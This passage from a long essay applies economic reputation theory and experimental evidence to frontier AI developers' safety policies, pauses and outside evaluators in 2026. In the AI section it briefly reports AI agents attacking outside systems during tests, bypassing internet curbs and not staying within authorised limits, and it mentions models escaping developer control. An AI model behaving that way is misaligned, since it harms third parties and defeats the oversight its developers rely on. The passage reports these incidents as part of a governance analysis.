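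| | Seller with cost 0.2 | Seller with cost 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium if buyers know her cost | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Best equilibrium if they do not | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Binding promise | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The high-cost seller gains because buyers may mistake her for the low-cost seller, who has nobody better to imitate. In the limit as the seller becomes perfectly patient, it does not matter how likely the low-cost type is. If the lowest possible cost were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the seller with a cost of 0.6 could earn 0.69, almost as much as she could with a binding promise.

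To earn this much, the seller has to shirk many times on buyers who trust her, and each time buyers learn something about her cost. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, the low-cost seller also shirks occasionally, so shirking damages a reputation without destroying it. When buyers are nearly sure that the seller has the lowest cost, a high-cost seller always shirks. After this damages her reputation, she sometimes works again to restore it. Eventually buyers stop learning, and no type can still profit from their uncertainty.

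The prosecutor can gain from uncertainty about her cost of lying in a similar way. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, assumes that judges learn after each case whether the defendant was guilty, and that no type of prosecutor would keep a promise against her own interest. If judges know her cost, her payoff cannot exceed 0.3, the share of guilty defendants, however patient she is. The judge will not convict everyone, so whenever he might convict, she must be willing to say something about an innocent defendant that leads to an acquittal. She would therefore do just as well by always saying such a thing when the defendant is innocent, and then only guilty defendants would be convicted. If judges do not know her cost, and think it may be almost as large as her gain from a conviction, every type can earn close to its commitment payoff in some equilibrium.

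Less honest types can do worse when observers think the prosecutor might be very honest. If she can only make recommendations and some possible types would never lie, types that are reluctant to lie can secure the payoff from telling the truth by imitating those that never lie. A prosecutor who wants to lie sometimes then cannot pass for one of these reluctant types, and may be unable to reach her commitment payoff.

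These two papers don't need to assume types that follow a rule regardless of their payoffs, but they describe only the best a player can do. *Trust and Betrayals* also has equilibria in which buyers never trust any seller, so a seller is guaranteed no more than her minmax payoff of 0.

### Observers who stay in the game

The counting argument relied on a short-run customer trusting the firm whenever she expects high effort today. A customer who will return tomorrow may refuse even then. Suppose she is certain that the firm will work today, but believes that a strategic firm will shirk forever after if she trusts it, and will work for her from tomorrow on if she refuses. If her discount factor is 0.9 and the firm is almost certainly strategic, trusting it today is worth about 0.1 to her and refusing is worth 0.9, so she refuses even though she correctly expects high effort today.

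The customer may also never learn that her fear is mistaken. The relative entropy bound limits how often observers can be wrong in predicting what they actually see. If the customer always refuses, she can predict the firm's conduct perfectly and still be wrong about how it would have responded to her trust. A short-run customer does not care about that response, because she will be gone by then.

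As Pei reports, Cripps and Thomas (1997) and Chan (2000) constructed equilibria in which the informed player does badly even though the other player sees its entire record and both are equally patient. When records are complete, patience helps the informed player build a reputation, but the other player's patience hinders this, so the informed player needs to be much more patient than its observers. In *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), Cripps and colleagues extend their result on the impermanence of reputations to an uninformed player who is also long-lived.

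The guarantee can survive if the observer has nothing to lose from future punishment. Suppose the chain store faces the same competitor in every market. Against a store that always fights, the competitor's best response is to stay out and get 0, which is also her minmax payoff. No future punishment can make her worse off for staying out, so the store can still build its reputation if it is much more patient than she is. The product choice game is different because a customer who trusts a hard-working firm gets 1 and can lose it.

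A little patience among observers need not matter much. Pei finds that his results in *Trust and Betrayals* still hold if buyers give a small weight to the future. A large crowd of long-lived customers can also behave like a series of short-run ones. The difficult cases arise when one observer is large enough for the long-run player to respond to her individually, and patient enough to care about that response.

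## What experiments and market data show

Laboratory experimenters can set the payoffs, the number of periods and the share of players who will keep to a fixed policy. Most of these experiments use short games with a known last period, like the chain-store game. Market studies cover real firms with lasting reputations, but researchers must infer effort and beliefs from ratings, sales or share prices.

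### The lending game

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested Kreps and Wilson's theory with a borrower who meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender knows how the borrower treated the earlier ones and decides whether to lend. If the lender makes a loan, the borrower repays or defaults. *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (Schmidt, 1994) gives the payoffs in the experiment's currency.

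| | Loan repaid | Loan not repaid | No loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 40 | −100 | 10 |
| Strategic borrower | 60 | 150 | 10 |

Camerer and Weigelt gave some borrowers payoffs that made them prefer to repay, and told lenders how common these honest borrowers were. The share was one in three in some sessions and one in ten in others.

With the payoffs above, a lender should lend only if the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or 79 per cent. A strategic borrower always defaults on the eighth loan, so the last lender must be 79 per cent sure that the borrower is honest. Earlier lenders need less confidence, because a strategic borrower may repay them to protect its reputation. The required belief falls by a factor of 11/14 with each step back, to 38 per cent for the fifth loan and 30 per cent for the fourth. If one borrower in three is honest, the first four lenders should lend. From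 the fourth loan to the seventh, a strategic borrower should default just often enough for a repayment to raise the next lender's belief to the required level.

The middle column of the table shows how often that is. The last column applies if lenders also expect 17 per cent of strategic borrowers to behave honestly.

| Loan | Predicted chance that a strategic borrower defaults | The same, with the extra 17 per cent |
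|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 0 |
| 5 | 35% | 14% |
| 6 | 42% | 42% |
| 7 | 56% | 56% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

After many repetitions of the eight-loan game, people behaved roughly as predicted. Strategic borrowers usually repaid early loans and defaulted more often towards the end. The main difference from the theory was that they started defaulting later than predicted, and they also defaulted less often. Lenders sometimes lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, which should never happen in the predicted equilibrium.

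Camerer and Weigelt proposed that lenders arrive with a "homemade" prior, a belief that some borrowers will repay even though their payoffs favour default. They put this prior probability at about 17 per cent. They then ran sessions with no honest borrowers, in which the theory predicts no lending, and again found that a prior of about 17 per cent fitted best.

Schmidt points out that each estimate used only the first period with a significant number of defaults, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He fitted several models to the full data, allowing a share of moves to be random. In the sessions without honest borrowers, the standard theory could fit the data only by treating every move as random. With a homemade prior, the share of random moves fell from 48 per cent in the first third of the data to 19 per cent in the last third, so people seem to have learned the game as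 they played. Letting players expect mistakes from one another did not improve the fit in these sessions unless they also expected some strategic borrowers to act honestly. A homemade prior explains each set of sessions fairly well, but Schmidt found that the size of the corrections differed between experimental designs, so it would not be safe to apply the figure of 17 per cent to a new game.

### Changing what the borrower gains from default

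Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, first repeated the lending game with Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs and got similar results. For a harder test, they then reduced what a strategic borrower earns by defaulting.

Oddly, the theory predicts that lenders will lend less often in the later periods if the payoff from default falls from 150 to 100. In those periods, a strategic borrower must be indifferent between defaulting now and repaying in the hope of defaulting on the next lender. When default pays 150, repaying costs 150 − 60 = 90 today. If the next lender lends, the borrower can default then and earn 150 instead of 10, a gain of 140. The next lender must therefore lend with probability 90/140, or 64 per cent. When default pays 100, the cost is 40 and the gain is 90, so the probability falls to 44 per cent. Strategic borrowers should default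 as often as before, because their default rate only has to keep lenders indifferent, and the lenders' payoffs have not changed.

Both predictions failed, and the response was the opposite of the predicted one. This would make sense if lenders reasoned that a smaller temptation makes default less likely. A homemade prior can't reconcile the theory with this result, because it can delay the first defaults but doesn't affect how the lending probability depends on the borrower's gain from default.

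Schmidt notes three differences from the original experiment. The game lasted six periods instead of eight, the experimenters repaid the loans of honest borrowers, and each borrower faced the same lender throughout. The last change could matter a good deal. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building*, an experimental study of chain-store and buyer-seller games, found that returning players challenge a reputation builder significantly more often than a series of one-time players do. In the equilibrium these experiments test, the kind of player should make no difference. But real reputation builders are more predictable than the theory requires, so returning players can use what they learn from a challenge.

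These differences may explain why lending levels differ between the two experiments, but they do not explain the response to the lower payoff, since Neral and Ochs used the same design before and after that change. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeat studies, lists no attempt to replicate their experiment, so the finding needs more support.

Schmidt also describes a 1992 experiment by Jung, Kagel and Levin on the chain-store game. Even when the experimenters gave no monopolist a reason to prefer fighting, early monopolists tried to build a reputation for it. Play departed from the theory in other ways, which homemade priors did not explain.

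These failures are stronger evidence against a particular equilibrium of a short game than against the guarantees for long games. Fudenberg and Levine's bound, for example, doesn't require anyone to randomise at exactly the right rate. The lending game is also a poor test of that bound, because a borrower who is refused a loan can't show that he would have repaid it.

### Hiding the record

Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, varied whether short-run players could see the long-run player's past choices. In theory, a visible record should help the long-run player in some of their games and do harm in others, as it does to the honest mechanic who avoids replacing engines.

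A visible record seldom did harm, and where it should have helped, it helped less than predicted. Grosskopf and Sarin also found that when concern for reputation conflicted with concern for the other player, concern for the other player was much stronger. The theory of bad reputation depends on concern for reputation being stronger. A mechanic who disliked harming a customer would be less willing to give her a useless tune-up to protect his reputation, and customers who knew that would have less reason to stay away. The experiment therefore suggests that the breakdown may be rarer among people than among players who care only about their own payoffs. It is weaker evidence that the breakdown is rare among firms whose managers never meet the customer.

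Sellers' good intentions alone do not seem to be enough to keep a market going. *Trust among Internet Traders* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) reports experiments in which sellers' own motives to be trustworthy did not sustain trade without a feedback system. Trade did much better when a well-designed record of past conduct supported those motives. This fits the homemade priors in the lending game. Some people behave honestly at a cost, which gives others a reason to imitate them while someone is keeping a record.

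Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2026) model a firm that can reform after damaging its reputation, and test the model in a laboratory experiment. In their model, the option to reform weakens the firm's incentive to behave well in the first place, because a lapse hurts it less. Delegating control to professional managers reduces this effect. Behaviour in the laboratory moved in the directions the model predicts, which supports the signs of the effects but provides little evidence of their size in a real firm.

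The lending and chain-store experiments all concern private values, since a lender cares only whether the borrower repays. Even results that matched the theory perfectly would not show what happens when customers also doubt the quality of the product. To test Pei's theory, an experimenter would have to add firms whose product is bad even when they work hard, and vary which firms find effort easier, since Pei's guarantee depends on that.

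### Restaurants and watermelons

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader later disputed this estimate, arguing that a large salmonella outbreak in southern California had raised admissions before the grades came in, so they would have fallen anyway.

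In a second study (2009), Jin and Leslie looked at restaurants' incentives before grade cards were introduced. Chain restaurants tended to be cleaner, but franchised branches took advantage of the chain's good name. Independent restaurants had a stronger incentive to be clean in areas with more repeat customers. These results agree with ordinary reputation theory, in which a firm works harder if more of its future income depends on its conduct today. Hygiene depends mostly on a restaurant's conduct, so the grade cards mainly made that conduct easier to see. The evidence does not show how customers would treat a careful restaurant they suspected of a lasting defect.

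Jie Bai's field experiment, *Melons as Lemons*, comes closer to the case of hidden quality. Watermelon sellers in a large Chinese city knew more than their customers about which melons were sweet, but did not sort them by quality. Bai gave some sellers ordinary sticker labels, which counterfeiters often copy, and others new laser-cut labels. Sellers with laser-cut labels offered better melons and earned higher profits. When the experiment ended and Bai stopped providing the laser-cut labels, the markets went back to how they had been.

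The difference between the two labels is relevant to the theory of observational learning described earlier, in which a certificate helps only if bad sellers can't produce it. The experiment also shows that a reputation can be profitable and still not be worth building for a small seller who has to pay for the technology. But sweetness varies from melon to melon, and a seller can choose which ones to label. The seller's situation is therefore more like the chef's daily catch than the toy company's permanent supplier, and the experiment did not test whether sellers' private costs make customers trust their selection.

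### What recalls say about lasting quality

Product recalls give the most direct evidence on a persistent state. Pei cites Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), who found that consumers changed their beliefs about toys still on sale after the recall of toys that had already left the market. If safety had nothing to do with the company or its suppliers, parents would learn nothing about current toys from the recall of a discontinued one. The finding supports the assumption that some part of quality is persistent and that customers know this.

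Investors respond to recalls too. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that share prices fell significantly after recalls of cars and drugs, and Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1987) found the same for severe recalls by Chrysler, Ford and General Motors. For toys, Ni, Flynn and Jacobs (2016) associate a recall announcement with a loss of 0.5 per cent of the company's market value. Pei takes these studies as evidence that recalls significantly lower the market's belief about quality. But share prices also reflect the expected cost of refunds, lawsuits and lost stock, so the falls do not measure customers' beliefs directly. An average loss of 0.5 per cent could come from a small change in beliefs about every company or a large change in beliefs about a few.

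None of these studies tests what a reputation does to the firm's later effort, which is the subject of Pei's prediction.

### An untested prediction about toy makers

In Pei's model, a patient firm behaves consistently if customers doubt its quality, but may behave erratically if they think well of it. If a safety recall lowers customers' confidence in a toy company's quality from above one half to below it, the company's visible effort on toy design, such as making toys fun to play with, should therefore become more constant over time. Pei writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had explored this link before.

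After a recall, each firm's effort should become more consistent, but the average across firms may not change. Some firms should settle on good design and others on poor design, so a study that looked only at average ratings could miss the effect. To test the prediction, a researcher would need to follow many companies for several periods before and after their recalls and check how well each company's effort in one period predicts its effort in the next.

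Pei suggests using customers' reviews to measure effort, because they mostly reflect design and other things customers can see. Surveys that asked buyers only about design would be better but more expensive. Both measures contain some error, and a recall may change how much. Suppose that the true correlation of effort from one period to the next rises from 0.6 to 1 after a recall. If 80 per cent of the variation in average ratings before the recall reflects real differences in effort, the measured correlation is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If sales then fall and the smaller number of reviews reduces that share to 50 per cent, the measured correlation becomes 1 × 0.5 = 0.50, so the data would show almost no change even if the prediction were exactly right.

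The researcher would also need to know what customers believed. If their confidence in a company's suppliers fell from 95 to 60 per cent, they would still be optimistic, so the theory predicts no particular change. A smaller drop, from 55 to 45 per cent, would make them pessimistic, and the theory does predict a change then. Share prices cannot distinguish these cases, but a survey of parents could, especially if it asked whether they would buy a well-designed toy from the company despite their doubts about its safety.

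Companies without recalls would have to serve as a comparison, but other firms' recalls might affect them too. After the many toy recalls of 2007, for example, parents may have come to doubt the whole industry. A recall can also change a firm in ways unrelated to Pei's argument. Managers may introduce a fixed design procedure or replace the supplier, and either could make effort steadier or change the hidden state.

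Failing to find the predicted increase would be hard to interpret, because the theory allows a well-regarded firm to be perfectly consistent before its recall. Finding a patient company that still alternates between good and bad design when customers clearly doubt it would be more informative. That would contradict the theorem if its other conditions held, including that effort costs less for a company with good suppliers than for one with bad suppliers.

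## What AI developers have promised and what observers can see

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable AI models. Observers can see which models a developer releases and read what it publishes about them, but they can't see the models it uses only in-house or how those models did in tests. Safety policies are promises about how the developer will act on this hidden information. Each policy is roughly a mapping from private signals to actions, like the defender's rule for its alarm, so a record of actions alone can't show whether the developer followed it.

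METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its policy that September.

### What the policies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It covers four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research, especially AI research. For each danger, a table describes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

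The threshold for automated AI research mattered most in 2026. A developer's models cross it if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, so if more computing power and better algorithms used to give a ninefold gain in a year, they would now give an 81-fold gain. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic expects such a doubling but has not observed it.

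Once models cross this threshold, Anthropic plans to strengthen security, keep complete logs of its critical development work and check its models' behavior more closely. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment on it publicly.

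Anthropic promises to delay development or release in two situations:

- It has, or will very soon have, a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

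Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival. It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about each Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, so outsiders will learn of every change but may get no advance notice.

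OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) added that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it goes to customers. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

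OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The critic found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that OpenAI generally does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

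Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* on 17 April 2026. The framework identifies levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. Where the danger is misuse, it now requires better protection against insiders and well-resourced thieves. According to Google (2026), an internal Launch Review forum approves model releases. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the stricter security but called the new governance section thin, because Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

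All three developers therefore decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. To check that decision, a customer would need the test results as well as the policy.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic has kept the most detailed public log of its changes.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready |
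| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research; replaces fixed tests with a general case that models are far enough from the thresholds |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds one for weapons programmes of moderately resourced states |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from its security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the general promise to pause; adds Risk Reports and public safety goals |
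| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies what doubling the rate of progress means; states that Anthropic may still pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires public notice of every redaction |

Until 2026, Anthropic's central promise was that it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low, as stated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under the original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this promise with plans for the company itself and separate recommendations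 for the industry.

Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on all developers. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

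Other observers focused more on what Anthropic had given up. Semafor's headline in February 2026 was *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and the newsletter Transformer called its article *The end of voluntary pauses*.

Anthropic's argument is serious, since a pause that only changed which company was in front might not make anyone safer. But the new promises are much harder for outsiders to check. Under the old promise, an observer who knew that a dangerous model lacked safeguards could conclude that Anthropic should stop. Now the observer also has to know how close competitors are and how good their precautions are. Anthropic expects that it will often lack this information itself and have to use its best judgement.

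The old promise was never completely fixed either, because Anthropic could always revise the policy. Some later revisions strengthened outside control, such as the trust's power over the choice of reviewers.

The July revision addressed a case in which AI tools make research much faster but other sources of progress slow by the same amount. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the overall rate of progress would not have increased. It explained that the threshold, which had proved difficult to define, is meant to detect the start of a process in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement.

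### Whether Anthropic kept to the text

In October 2024, Anthropic published its own list of failures to follow the first version to the letter. Anthropic (2026) still has the list on its page of policy updates:

1. It completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
2. It changed a test of models' ability to work autonomously without updating the policy, although one could read the policy as requiring an update.
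3. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
4. Tests in one area were not designed to show that models were still a factor of six in scale below the danger level, as the policy had specified.

Anthropic judged that none of these had created more than minimal risk. In two cases, it also relaxed the requirement, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replacing the factor of six with informal estimates. Both changes may have been reasonable, since a rushed evaluation can be worse than a late one. But a developer can always comply if it changes its policy to match its practice, so observers need to track changes to the policy as well as breaches of it.

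The list also depends on Anthropic's own account of its conduct. The current policy requires an outside review of compliance about once a year, but that review covers procedures, not whether Anthropic judged risks correctly.

Some of the newer goals have dates, which makes them easier to follow. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company planned in February 2026 to build a system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. By January 2027, the system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders who looked for them in return for rewards. Anthropic reported that it had reached this goal on 6 October. The date is public, but Anthropic itself compared the system's performance with that of the outsiders.

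A more important test of Anthropic's claims about automated research came on 5 November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR relied mainly on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and a private version of it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also found that the public report understated how much progress was speeding up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

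METR based a second report on about 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. The estimate is slightly below the threshold, which is a doubling of the rate, but the interval includes it. Someone could therefore cite either 1.9 or the upper part of the range, depending on whether they wanted the threshold to apply. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

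Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its position in a prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two versions. In the earlier one, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment of 10 November, it wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that it did not think the model had met the threshold but that this assessment was uncertain.

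As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The determination also shows that Anthropic's July revision did not make the threshold impossible to reach. But Anthropic made the determination five days after METR's review, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have done so then without the review and the share sale.

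### Pauses and delays in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had attacked outside systems during tests. Over the following months, both companies announced measures that slowed their own work.

| Disclosed | Developer | Conduct | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | Company announcement |
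| 31 August | Anthropic | Paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Company announcement |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Paused most other work with its most capable models that involved tools | Company report |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Press report, which the company later confirmed |
| November | Anthropic | Postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January | Essay by its chief executive |

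OpenAI's first pause followed an unusually quick disclosure. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this finding and the attack by OpenAI's agents as reasons for stronger safeguards. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) for models meant for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

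Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had also stopped external cyber evaluations.

The September pause was broader. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) quoted OpenAI's decision to stop other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. OpenAI made resuming conditional on confidence in additional safeguards, but only OpenAI could judge when it had met that condition.

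The *Wall Street Journal* first reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters's account of that report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI itself named the model as one it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

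Anthropic's delay in November was at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that no incident had prompted the decision. A six-week delay can put a developer at a disadvantage when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. According to the developers' accounts, no court or regulator forced any of the measures listed in the table.

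Still, outsiders can't easily tell how much developers gave up to do any of this. The public can see that a model has not come out, but a company that was behind schedule could give safety as the reason. A pause in training is even harder to confirm, because nobody outside the company can see when a training run would otherwise have started or what its engineers did in the meantime.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how job candidates respond to such conduct. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he has an obvious interest in it, but it suggests that good safety conduct can help a developer attract staff as well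 as customers.

### What the public record leaves out

The models that outsiders can test are often not the best ones a developer has. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October 2026. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These estimates came from informal polls and are weak evidence of actual productivity, but outsiders could not have made even a rough estimate for a model they had never seen.

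Leaving out internal models can change the conclusion. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is much harder to defend with the internal models included. Adding them raised the estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Anthropic removed material from both the Risk Report and METR's findings, including some that had influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show others how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

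The details that would let an outsider verify a claim about dangerous progress may also help a competitor make that progress. One solution is to show the details to a few trusted outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators could watch models during training, follow decisions about the models, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They could therefore see much that is missing from the public record.

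Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. There were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

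METR is more independent because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it has accepted free use of their models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what was removed.

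Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level. The developer also still chooses the evaluator. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish.

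OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment but had not yet presented its own plan in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

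### The accord and the laws

On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes one of the accord's terms as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary. A company that broke it would mainly risk criticism.

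AI developers later made more voluntary promises. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten general principles for responsible development.

According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act drew on the developers' policies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

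Anthropic has also proposed a federal law requiring outside evaluation. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers and would have to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. To block a model, the government would have to show a federal judge a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In November it was still an early private draft, one of several proposals under consideration in Congress.

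## Applying the tests to an AI developer's safety policy

The results for the defender, the chef and the toy company can be applied to an AI developer's safety policy, though neither Luo and Wolitzky nor Pei wrote about AI developers. The mapping below, the release example and the numbers calculated from it are inferences from their theorems, and nobody has tested them on real developers.

### Who plays which part

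The developer is the long-run player, and the observers are its customers and the governments that could restrict its models. Customers fit the observer's role well because one customer's choice this month hardly affects what the developer does next. Large governments are a poor fit because they will still be there in ten years and the developer responds to each one individually.

Either of two hidden facts can serve as the state. The first is how dangerous a model is, which changes from one release to the next, like the chef's catch. The second is how sound the developer's methods are, meaning whether its tests find dangers and its safeguards contain them. This may stay the same for years, like the toy company's supplier.

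The commitment type is a developer that would keep to its policy whatever the consequences, perhaps because of its founders' convictions or a board that can overrule its managers.

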